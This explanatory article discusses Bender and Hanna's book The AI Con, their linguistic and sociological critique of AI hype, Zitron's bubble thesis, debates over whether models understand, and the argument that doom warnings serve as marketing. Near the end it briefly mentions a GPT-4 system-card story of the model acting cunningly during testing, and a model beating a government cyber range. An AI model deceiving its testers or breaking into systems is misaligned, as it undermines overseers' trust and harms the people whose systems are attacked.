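# Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's The AI Con in the 2025 podcast interviews, and the question of a Better Offline episode

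## The book, its authors and the search for a Better Offline interview

*The AI Con* is a book by the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. It came out on 13 May 2025, the date announced in an episode of the podcast The Vocal Fries, also titled *The AI Con*. Bender and Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing term, that talk of all-powerful machines serves the companies selling them, and that workers bear much of the harm. They made this argument in dozens of interviews that year. A reputed 2025 interview with the technology critic Ed Zitron on his podcast *Better Offline* most likely never took place. It does not appear in the show's episode lists or in Bender and Hanna's own lists of their appearances.

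A large language model (LLM) is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train further to follow instructions and solve tasks. ChatGPT runs on one. AI hype means claims about automated systems that go beyond the evidence and help sell those systems or attract investment. A booster believes that AI will soon bring very large benefits and that companies should build it quickly. "Doomer" is the critics' word for someone who believes advanced AI may kill or disempower humanity. Bender and Hanna reject both positions.

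Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington and was lead author on the 2021 paper from which critics took the phrase "stochastic parrot", meaning a language model that strings word forms together by probability without reference to meaning. Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and, according to 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)*, a lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley. They got to know each other on Twitter and in 2020 joined a group writing research papers, including one on the failings of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems. On the third-anniversary episode of their own podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2025), Bender recalled that they had written papers, op-eds and a book together before they first met in person in March 2025.

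Before they started that podcast, Bender and Hanna were already picking apart inflated claims in threads and blog posts. Bender asked a group chat how to respond to claims made in a video, and a colleague suggested imitating *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, an American television series whose characters heckle bad films. The two then used a live stream to go through an essay by the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, which Medium listed as an hour's read, too long for a thread. The streams began in August 2022, some months before ChatGPT's release, and became a podcast in spring 2023, as Bender explained in Tech Policy Press' *Taking on the AI Con*.

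The book takes the same approach at greater length. The publisher's description of Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* opens with questions such as whether AI will take over the world and whether scientists have created an artificial lifeform that thinks for itself. The authors' answers begin "no" and "they wish". In its announcement of a campus event, *AI Con*, the University of Virginia says the book teaches readers to spot hype, take it apart, and recognise the power grabs behind it. Magazines ran excerpts on government officials who hand their work to chatbots, on the hidden labour behind AI products, and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a proposed system that would match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks.

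Chapter seven lists questions that Bender and Hanna want people to ask anyone proposing an AI system. On the anniversary episode, Hanna went through several of them for a software engineer whose employer, a news agency, wanted AI so as not to miss out. She asked what the system is for, what goes in and what should come out, how anyone would know that the output is correct, where the data came from, and under what conditions people worked on it. She added a question about whether an ordinary deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, could do the job instead.

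### The missing interview

In February 2024 Zitron launched *Better Offline*, a weekly show from Cool Zone Media and iHeartPodcasts about the technology industry's influence on society. On the show's page, Cool Zone Media promises to expose the schemes of everyone from cryptocurrency scammers to venture capitalists. Bender and Hanna would have been natural guests. On 9 April 2025 Zitron and three journalists made fun of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress described in the episode's blurb as "goofy" fan fiction. Twelve days later Bender and Hanna devoted an episode of their own podcast to what was evidently the same scenario.

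The records, however, suggest that no such interview took place. Podcast directories' copies of the Better Offline episode list for 2025, which run to 19 December, contain no episode with Bender or Hanna. One directory's list covers the twenty episodes from 25 June to 21 August, when Bender and Hanna were still giving interviews every few days. The show is also missing from the podcast entries on Bender's *Media* page and from The AI Con's *News* page, which goes up to 29 October 2025. It is not among the six favourite appearances that Bender and Hanna (2025) picked in *THE AI CON Publicity Tour*, an issue of their newsletter. The episode list of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 does not name Zitron as a guest between January 2025 and February 2026.

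This evidence has gaps. The third-party directories can miss episodes. They may not fully cover the weeks before 20 February 2025, and they do not cover the last days of December. Some give only titles, and a title like "The Academics That Think ChatGPT Is BS", which Zitron re-ran on 13 August, does not name the guests. Bender describes her page as "selected links", and it lacks at least one interview, on *The Maris Review*, that the book's page includes. On the anniversary episode, Bender asked whether she and Hanna had kept any interviews off the book's page because they were too frustrating, and Hanna seemed to answer that there were a few.

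Still, Bender and Hanna listed even community radio stations and small podcasts, so they would hardly have left out a well-known show whose host shares much of their outlook. Without a recording or transcript, nobody has grounds to attribute a statement to a *Better Offline* conversation between the three.

Bender and Hanna's arguments are on record in interviews with other podcasts. The AI Con page lists interviews on the *Big Technology Podcast* (14 May 2025), *Tech Won't Save Us* (22 May), *Tech Policy Press* (1 June), *This Machine Kills* (4 June) and *Close All Tabs*, from the San Francisco broadcaster KQED (15 October).

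### Zitron's case, and how it has fared

Zitron also uses the word "con", but mostly in a financial sense. Large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft buy enormous numbers of graphics processors, the chips on which AI systems run, and build data centres to house them. This spending makes sense only if customers will eventually pay more for AI than it costs to provide, and Zitron thinks they will not. In WNYC Studios' *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron*, he pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had produced a competitive model using 2,048 chips, while the big American firms own hundreds of thousands. He reasoned that if so few were enough, the industry needed far fewer than investors had supposed.

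He developed the argument over the summer of 2025 in a three-part series, "The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble", and then in "The AI Money Trap". In a monologue on 1 August, "Annualized Revenues Are BS", he criticized AI start-ups' habit of multiplying one month's sales by twelve and presenting the result as a yearly figure. That figure overstates the year's revenue if the month was unusually good or if customers leave. For the third part of "The Case Against Generative AI", Better Offline advertised his figures for how many people pay for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

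Much of Zitron's argument depends on two companies, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. In January 2026, according to the listing for Better Offline's *CES 2026* coverage, he gave a monologue on why the bubble could not survive the collapse of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In an episode of 1 May, he said the two companies account for 70 to 80% of Amazon's and Microsoft's AI revenue and capacity. On his account, both lose a lot of money, so the demand that appears to justify the data centres comes largely from firms that cannot pay for it out of their own earnings. If one of them fails, the cloud companies lose a large part of their AI business at once. By June, in Newcomer Podcast's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic & Why the Whole Thing Is a Con* (2026), he had added that flat subscription prices hide what the products cost to run. His host, Eric Newcomer, disputed the case throughout.

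Bender and Hanna's objections come instead from linguistics, particularly what a language model can and cannot do with meaning, and from the sociology of work. When people on the book tour asked Hanna what would happen once the bubble popped, she found the question surreal. She said on the anniversary episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that it would probably be bad, since so much AI investment was propping up the American economy, but that she was not a labour economist and could not really answer. Bender also said that she was not an economist.

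The distinction matters because one argument could be right and the other wrong. A company might make a large profit from text that means nothing, and it might do so by worsening people's jobs. Zitron would then be wrong, and Bender and Hanna would have more to complain about than before. A system might also understand every word and still cost more to run than anyone will pay. Neither a crash nor a boom would therefore show whether the linguistic argument is right.

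Zitron had been making these forecasts for some time. Better Offline released "Are We At Peak AI?", about four problems he considered almost impossible to overcome, on 10 April 2024, and "The AI Bubble Is Bursting" two days later. In August 2024 he was already describing the collapse as under way. The blurb for his April 2025 panel refers to "the collapse of the AI bubble" and, in the same sentence, to what will follow once it "truly bursts".

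The AI bubble has not burst as of the end of 2026. Xinhua reported in "Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth" (November 2026) that quarterly revenue at Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, had doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion, with data centres supplying about 93% of it. The lesson Zitron drew from DeepSeek has not held up either, since cheaper training did not shrink the market for chips. In July 2025, in the final part of the "Hater's Guide" on Better Offline, he also claimed that AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, "don't really exist". That claim is now plainly false. OpenAI reported in "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

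His central financial claim is harder to judge. Nvidia's sales are its customers' expenses, and one would expect chip sales to soar in a bubble as they would in a sound expansion, until the buyers run out of money. The figures show that the spending has continued, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic will earn it back. Zitron's claim that OpenAI will fail is conditional, and since the company is still in business, nothing has yet tested it. His timing has been wrong repeatedly for more than two years, and anyone who acted on the April 2024 episodes would have missed most of the boom.

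### Ridicule as a method

Zitron, like Bender and Hanna, believes in making fun of people. He released a two-part episode called "Make Fun Of Them" on 9 and 11 July 2025. Bender and Hanna titled their anniversary episode "Three Years of Ridicule as Praxis", where "praxis" means putting a theory into practice.

The targets differ somewhat. Zitron's "them" are the men who run the technology companies, and he complains that journalists treat their vaguest remarks with deference. Bender and Hanna usually start with a paper, an essay or a product video and go through it closely, including any footnotes, often with a guest who knows the field. At its best, this is a humorous review that listeners can check against the source even if they dislike the jokes.

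To explain why laughter should work better than plain rebuttal, Bender compares hype to a virus. She said that most of the world had no immunity to it in 2022, and that the show is a kind of vaccine. Hanna told a parent worried about chatbots that forbidding them will make children want them, but that children can tell what is not cool. Bender suggested collecting the funnier failures for teaching, such as Google's AI search summary recommending glue to keep the cheese on a pizza.

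There is little evidence that any of this changes minds. Hanna reported 250,000 downloads since the show began, about 124,000 of them in roughly the first nine months of 2025, compared with at most about 94,000 in all of 2024. She credits the book for part of this growth. But download counts don't show whether listeners are former AI boosters who were persuaded or people who already disliked chatbots.

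People who use ridicule also risk dismissing a result before they have looked at it. On the same episode, a listener asked about reports that systems from Google and OpenAI had solved most or all of the problems at the 2025 ICPC, an international programming contest for university students. Hanna said she did not know the contest. She then suggested that the companies had probably relied on brute force, as she believed they had with mathematics olympiad problems, and that parts of the contest were likely to be in the training data. It is fair to ask how many attempts the systems made, and anyone can look that up. Her suggestion about the training data is weaker, because the organisers write new problems for each final.

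## Why Bender and Hanna reject the terms AI and AGI

Hanna guessed that the contest systems had relied on brute force and familiar problems, which fits the broader view she shares with Bender. They hold that the label "AI" lumps unlike technologies together, that language models do not understand language, and that AGI is too poorly defined to be a scientific goal. Each claim needs its own evidence. Showing that the label is vague, for example, does not show that the models lack understanding, and a model without understanding might still prove a theorem.

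### One name for many technologies

In a passage of the book quoted in Voices of VR's *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI*, Bender and Hanna write, "To put it bluntly, 'AI' is a marketing term". They mean that sellers use the phrase when they stand to profit if buyers believe the product resembles a person. The term's history gives them some support. The mathematician John McCarthy coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. Bender and Hanna recount in *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine* that he needed a name to cover several existing research communities and wanted to keep out Norbert Wiener, the pioneer of the neighbouring field of cybernetics. Bender's encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the name had to appeal to the funder.

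Her entry lists some of what the term covers today: programs that predict the shape of a protein, play Go, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces, or supposedly tell from a face whether someone is a criminal. She objects to the grouping because it lets sellers use one product's success to make another more believable. A buyer impressed by a fluent chatbot may be readier to believe in the criminal-spotting program, although the chatbot's success is no evidence for it. She also told GeekWire that the phrase is "inherently anthropomorphizing", since people would expect a tool that adjusts sound levels to do only that, but might expect much more from an "artificial intelligence". In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend describing what people use a system for and naming those people as the ones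 who act.

A broad name can be reasonable, as "medicine" is for both aspirin and heart surgery. The advice to ask which system someone means is still good, particularly for a public body about to buy one. Bender also writes that the systems behind all these functions are separate and purpose-built, and that the appearance of a single flexible machine is an illusion. That is still true of specialised protein programs and face matchers, but no longer of the leading chatbots, where one general model translates, writes software, interprets photographs and works on open problems in mathematics.

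### The argument from form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, set out the case against machine understanding ("NLU" is natural language understanding). They wrote when GPT-2 was among the best-known models, and they defined a language model narrowly, as a system that developers train only to predict strings of text. Their argument has this shape:

1. A language model's training data consist only of form, meaning the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a text file.
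2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to work out that relation.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning from its training.

The paper defines meaning as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, where E contains expressions, I contains communicative intents (what a speaker wants to get across), and M pairs each expression with the intents it can evoke. Understanding an expression e means recovering the intent i behind it. Dictionary meanings help, but a listener usually needs more. One of the paper's examples is the advice never to invite "two China trips" to the same party, where the listener has to work out that a China trip is a person who has recently been to China. A text file with that sentence and millions like it does not contain the speaker's intention, the guests or the party.

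The octopus thought experiment is meant to show why this matters. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

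As long as the two are only chatting, the octopus may go undetected, because small talk needs little beyond coherence. Next A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus cannot connect "coconut" or "rope" with any object, but it has noticed that B answered similar messages with praise, so it replies, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus fails because useful advice depends on knowing what sticks and bears are like. They gave much the same plea to GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

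In another version, quoted in Observational Epidemiology's *Trip to the library* (2025), Bender replaces the octopus with a person who has a library of Thai books but knows no Thai. The person is intelligent enough, but more Thai books would not help.

The octopus resembles the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's 1980 story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing the language. Searle granted that the man's answers might be perfect and denied only that he understood them. Bender and Koller went further and predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, so this part of their argument can be tested on actual machines.

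### What the "Stochastic Parrots" paper added

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) addressed not only understanding but also how big a language model should be. Larger models cost more money and use more energy, and the four authors argued that marginalised communities are the least likely to benefit and the most likely to suffer the environmental damage. Very large collections of internet text also overrepresent dominant viewpoints, and their size makes it hard to know what is in them. The authors wanted developers to weigh these problems first, choose and document their data carefully, and pursue research other than building ever larger models.

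The public remembers the parrot analogy better than most of that. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) introduces a staged debate over whether chatbots really understand, with Bender on one side. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, calls the analogy "increasingly contested" and notes that Bender and a co-author, Margaret Mitchell, both published updates on it in 2026.

Bender argues that chatbots seem to understand because their readers supply the meaning, as A did for the octopus. Drawing on research in linguistics, she says that a reader considers what the writer knows and what the writer thinks the audience knows, then infers what such a person must have been trying to convey with these words. This is more active than the common view of reading, in which a writer packs meaning into words and a reader unpacks it. Making sense of a text therefore involves imagining a mind behind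 it, and people do this by reflex even when there is no mind there.

Her historical example is ELIZA, a program the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It followed simple rules. If a user typed "You hate me", it might swap the pronouns and ask what made the user think so. Weizenbaum expected the illusion to end for anyone who saw the rules, and was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

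Readers would imagine a mind whether or not a program understands, so they have good reason to distrust a feeling of being understood. But this doesn't show that a given program lacks understanding. To argue that, Bender needs the premises about form.

### How the premises have aged

The premise about training data no longer fits the leading systems. Developers now train models on pictures as well as text, connect them to tools, and reward them for solving tasks whose answers a computer can check. *Polly Wants a Better Argument* makes this objection and adds that the argument was already outdated when it first appeared, since researchers were training programs on captioned images by 2015.

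That is unfair to the 2020 paper, which leaves such systems out. Bender and Koller conceded that a model might learn meaning from text combined with "grounding data", such as photographs. They also argued that a model that has seen only Java code cannot be expected to run a program, because nothing in its data connects code with results. Colleagues pointed out that public code includes unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could learn the meaning of Java from such tests if its developers had equipped it to interpret them.

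Training on checkable tasks does this on a huge scale. Developers run the model's program, or pass its proof to a checker, and adjust the model according to the result. They also adjust it according to people's ratings of its answers, which carry some information about what those people wanted. Current models therefore get at least part of what the octopus lacked, by the standards of the 2020 paper. Bender still writes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that "at a fundamental level they are also only manipulating linguistic form". She needs a further argument for why pictures, checkers and ratings do not count. She might reply that a picture reaches the model only as a string of numbers, but the eye also sends the brain only electrical signals, and nobody concludes that people are cut off from the world.

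The journalist Robert Wright also disputes the definition of meaning in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers. Wright illustrates this with a chart that scores animals on deadliness and speed, giving the rattlesnake 8 and 3 and the tiger 10 and 10. With thousands of such dimensions, words with related meanings lie close together. Wright calls this a map of meaning, comparable in function to whatever represents a tiger in a brain. Bender and Koller had already argued that similarity between words is a weak reflection of meaning, because it relates words to one another but not to actual things such as tigers. Wright replies that a model connected to a camera can recognise an apple and suggest what to cook with it.

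Wright uses "understanding" to mean processing information in broadly the way a brain does when a person understands, leaving consciousness aside. Bender and Koller mean recovering what a speaker intends, and they point out that infants learn this through shared attention with other people. In one study they cite, babies picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a person in the room but not from television. This is strong evidence about babies, though only weak evidence about what other learners could do. When Wright debated Bender and Hanna in January 2026, in *The Case Against AI*, they spent about twenty of the seventy minutes on stochastic parrots, the Chinese Room, the inner workings of models and whether AIs understand. No benchmark can settle which definition to use. Current models plausibly have part of what understanding requires under Wright's definition, while under Bender and Koller's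 the question is how much of a speaker's intent they recover.

Several predictions based on the remaining premise, that form alone is too poor to learn from, have failed. A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* pointed out the most awkward failure. The 2020 paper says that no pure language model could complete the phrase "Three plus five equals", but GPT-3, which OpenAI trained only to predict text and released that same year, could do sums of this size. Any current chatbot will also give sensible advice about using sticks against a bear. Bender and Koller thought that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up its impersonation. They underestimated how far a system can generalise from text written by people who were dealing with real ropes and bears.

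They anticipated a possible counterexample in translation. They wrote that if programs trained on unpaired texts in two languages ever translated as well as those trained on matched examples, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggested it might only show that accurate translation does not require understanding. If someone reasons this way about every task, no machine's success can refute the argument, but the argument also can't predict what machines will fail at.

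### Claims about ability, and the record of 2026

The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a lecture in which Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She compared asking a model a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers.

Taken literally, that is false. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Alpöge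 guided the approach, so Claude did not work alone. But chance does not produce millions of consecutive valid steps, and Claude could not have copied the proof from its training data, because no one had proved the hypothesis before.

Bender's remark could be read more mildly to mean that developers train models to produce plausible text, and truth is a by-product. That fairly described early chatbots, but it does not describe training in which a checker rejects wrong answers.

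Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive puzzles, have risen just as fast. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in "ARC-AGI-3" (March 2026), people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize's results in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

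Bender makes two general objections to such scores. She writes that claims about a model's "capabilities" extrapolate from a limited set of test questions, and that what testers call reasoning may be only a model of which words tend to follow which. The first objection doesn't apply to the Riemann proof, which was not a benchmark. The second is about what to call the process and doesn't affect the proof's validity.

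A different result does support her warning about extrapolation. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, a large difference that doesn't show up on Epoch's index of benchmarks, where the two roughly tie.

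The Guardian called The AI Con "refreshingly sarcastic", as quoted by Tech Policy Press. Scroll.in praised its explanations of how AI models work but wrote of Bender and Hanna's "immovable scepticism" and found that their many examples tended to blur together. The New York Review of Books, quoted on the book's page, accepted the central claim and wrote that language models lack "the ability to make mental models of the world and the self". Immovability now looks like the more serious of Scroll.in's criticisms, because Bender's 2026 entry keeps the 2020 conclusion even though the systems it describes are now trained in ways that the original argument expressly set aside.

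### AGI as a goal

Bender and Hanna object that AGI has no agreed definition, however capable the machines are. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) collects definitions from the people trying to build AGI. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said he had no pithy one-sentence definition. In a leaked agreement, Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit. That threshold is precise, but it measures commercial success, so a dull product with a monopoly could meet it. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) also found definitions "all over the map", from human-level intelligence to a new form of superintelligent life.

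Bender's encyclopedia entry traces some of the confusion to the word "general". Researchers say that a system generalises when it works on data it has not seen before. They also call a method general when they can train it afresh for many different tasks. Neither sense means that a system learns as flexibly as a person does, but Bender argues that researchers have offered large datasets and long lists of subtasks as proof of such flexibility. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes the related argument that talk of AGI has mired the field in controversy instead of giving it a common aim, and has made it harder to say which goals are worthwhile.

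The late-2026 record supports this. A person could reasonably conclude from the Riemann proof that AGI has arrived, or from Epoch's staff tasks that it is some way off. But the vagueness of the goal is not evidence about how much particular systems can do. Hanna and Bender treated the prospect of programs "doing science autonomously" as part of the myth, along with a forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI would help eliminate all diseases within five to ten years. Hassabis's forecast has not come true so far, but their dismissal of autonomous science already looks wrong in mathematics.

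A vague goal helps a company raise money, because investors cannot easily show that it has missed a target nobody defined. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes AGI's supposed power to transform society as central to the sales pitch. Bender and Hanna, in *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, an excerpt from the book, cite $41.5 billion in venture deals for generative AI firms in 2023. They say that the promise of AGI also helped motivate Stargate, the data-centre programme announced beside President Trump in January 2025, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives had passed. It is hard to say how much of the money depended on the term AGI, because investors could also see products with paying customers.

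Their most contentious charge is against the idea of "intelligence" itself. In 2023 a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck, later Bender's opponent in the museum debate, posted a paper claiming that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. An early version took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 Wall Street Journal editorial, signed by 52 psychologists, that defended *The Bell Curve*, a book that attributes differences in intelligence between racial groups mostly to genetics. Bender and Hanna conclude that general intelligence cannot be measured, that people have long used the idea to justify inequality, and that talk of "superintelligence" extends the same ranking of people to machines.

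The history is real, but it isn't enough to establish Bender and Hanna's whole conclusion. A concept with ugly origins may still pick out something measurable, and a developer can compare two programs on a set of puzzles without believing anything about heredity or race. The exchange with Bubeck did more damage to the paper's science. When Bender and Hanna told him where the definition came from, his team quickly removed both it and the citation, which left a paper about the first sparks of general intelligence without a well-sourced definition of general intelligence.

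## The claim that warnings of AI doom are marketing

Bender and Hanna think, roughly, that if superintelligence is part of a sales pitch, people who say they fear it may be helping with the sale. On KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* in October 2025, Bender said that "the doomers and the boosters are two sides of the same coin". She said both groups believe that AI is a real thing, imminent and inevitable, and differ only over whether it will kill everyone or solve everyone's problems.

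The comparison combines four claims: boosters and doomers both assume the technology is immensely powerful; warnings of extinction advertise that power; those warnings draw attention and regulation away from people whom automated systems already harm; and the promises and the warnings come from the same futurist movements. Someone could accept the first and last claims and still think the warnings are sincere, or even correct.

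### From the pause letter to the book

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked AI developers to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and it cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. The paper's authors replied nine days later. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

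DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asks regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell said the letter's view of AI benefited FLI's supporters. Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to FLI, signed the letter and announced his own AI company that July.

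By August 2023 Bender and Hanna were criticizing the companies. Hundreds of industry leaders had signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with nuclear war and pandemics. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the two argue that corporate labs publish alarming reports without peer review, doomers cite the reports, and regulators end up studying imaginary scenarios instead of wrongful arrests, housing discrimination and wage theft by management software. The magazine's print edition used the blunter title "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction".

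The book opens with a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps the public in awe of the people building the technology. They contrast it with the cases of two people Detroit police arrested because of mistaken face matches: Robert Williams, who was arrested in front of his young daughters, and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. They are right that numbers so far apart are not a measurement, but the wide range doesn't justify assuming the probability is zero.

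Calling the warnings a ruse suggests that the people making them don't believe them. On the podcast All Tomorrows, Bender acknowledged that some of the people selling the technology "seem to be true believers", while plenty of others cynically want quick money. The AI Con takes a similar line and adds that what matters is whether they can sell it. That makes the charge easier to defend, since it no longer depends on knowing what Sam Altman believes, but the charge is then about what the warnings do rather than why people make them.

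### What boosters and doomers share

People who warn of AI doom and people who market AI both assume that the technology is powerful, since nobody fears extinction from a weak one. But they can still disagree about whether the danger is acceptable, and that disagreement is what matters to the people who would be exposed to it.

Many of the people Bender means don't think AI is inevitable, though she also says that both groups do. People who ask for a six-month pause don't believe that AI is unstoppable. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI as an existential threat and called for an international treaty like those on nuclear weapons. One of his guests, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, said he hoped that public opposition would let governments "change course". Bender and Hanna played clips of the panel on their podcast.

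The claim about common origins usually goes by the name TESCREAL, an acronym Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are, roughly, hopes that people will outgrow their biology, merge with machines or spread through space. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do the most good with limited money, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future. In a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), the 2023 statement already tied FLI to a future in which "radically enhanced posthumans" colonise space and create trillions of digital people. The notes to Bender and Hanna (2025), in *AGI*, describe the scenario AI 2027 as resting on "TESCREAL nonsense".

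The critics' worry is partly about arithmetic. Bender has mocked a longtermist estimate of 10^58 future people. If that figure is right and some project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion billion, or 10^-18, the expected gain is 10^58 × 10^-18 = 10^40 lives. The project then outranks anything one could do for Robert Williams, or for everybody now alive, so a person who reasons this way will neglect present harms.

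Most of the recent warnings, however, do not depend on this arithmetic about posthumans. The Center for AI Safety reports in "AISN #81" (September 2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade. He may be badly wrong, but if he is right, the expected deaths run to hundreds of millions of people who are alive today.

There is evidence that AI hype and warnings of AI doom have common roots. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* traces the doomer movement to the online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Members had nightmares over a thought experiment in which a future AI tortures everyone who failed to help create it. The magazine's writer adds that this background is no reason to dismiss Yudkowsky.

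Hanna told KQED that boosters and doomers are often "the same people". Her example was AI 2027's lead author, who "works at OpenAI", according to the computer-generated transcript, but he had left in 2024. Even if Hanna said "worked" and the transcript is wrong, the example supports her opponents' view better than hers, because he quit the company and then published a warning about companies like it.

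People with common roots don't always want the same thing. Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University, complained in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) that effective altruists were pouring money into congressional primaries, and said they were "beefing with the tech right". The two factions are paying to defeat each other's candidates, so it is odd to call them two sides of the same coin.

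### Frightening talk as a sales method

Zitron took up the theme in a monologue of 17 April 2026 called "On Dangerous Rhetoric". According to Better Offline's description, he argued that the AI labs' talk of capabilities and lost jobs was terrifying people who were already on edge. He wanted Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to start talking about language models as normal software. Five days later he and the computer scientist Cal Newport discussed what the listing calls "the Claude Mythos marketing scam". Claude Mythos is an Anthropic model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

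The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no model to sell, has tested that skill. It reported in "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date" (December 2026) that in April an early version of Mythos had become the first model to beat the institute's small practice network. The network was weakly defended, so the result did not show that Mythos could break into a bank. Still, "scam" is the wrong word for a product that passed a government test no earlier model had passed.

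Newport himself doubts the marketing theory. On his podcast, he observed that AI executives "seem to be going out of their way to terrify their potential customers", and played a clip of Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman predicting the automation of nearly all knowledge work within a year. He concluded that they were talking the way everyone they knew talked, not "playing 4D chess" to attract investment. His explanation fits the claim about shared circles.

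### Testing the marketing account

A motive to say something does not make it false. Locksmiths profit from the fear of burglary, but burglary is a real risk. The same reasoning applies to the critics' motives. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* quotes Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who suggests that parts of the left deny AI's importance because admitting it would spoil their picture of the technology industry "as vapid and superficial". He may be right, but that would not show whether AI is important.

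If warnings of AI doom are mainly advertising, they should come mostly from companies that sell AI, make the product look impressive, and stop once they start to cost those companies money.

Some of the evidence fits this claim well. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a "system card" describing the model's tests and failures. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the card includes an often-repeated story of the model's cunning but leaves out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. The magazine calls such stories "the best advertising money can't buy". In BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (April 2026), tech leaders reply that they are only warning of what is coming and that safety is a top priority. Bender answers there that the warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power",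 as quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

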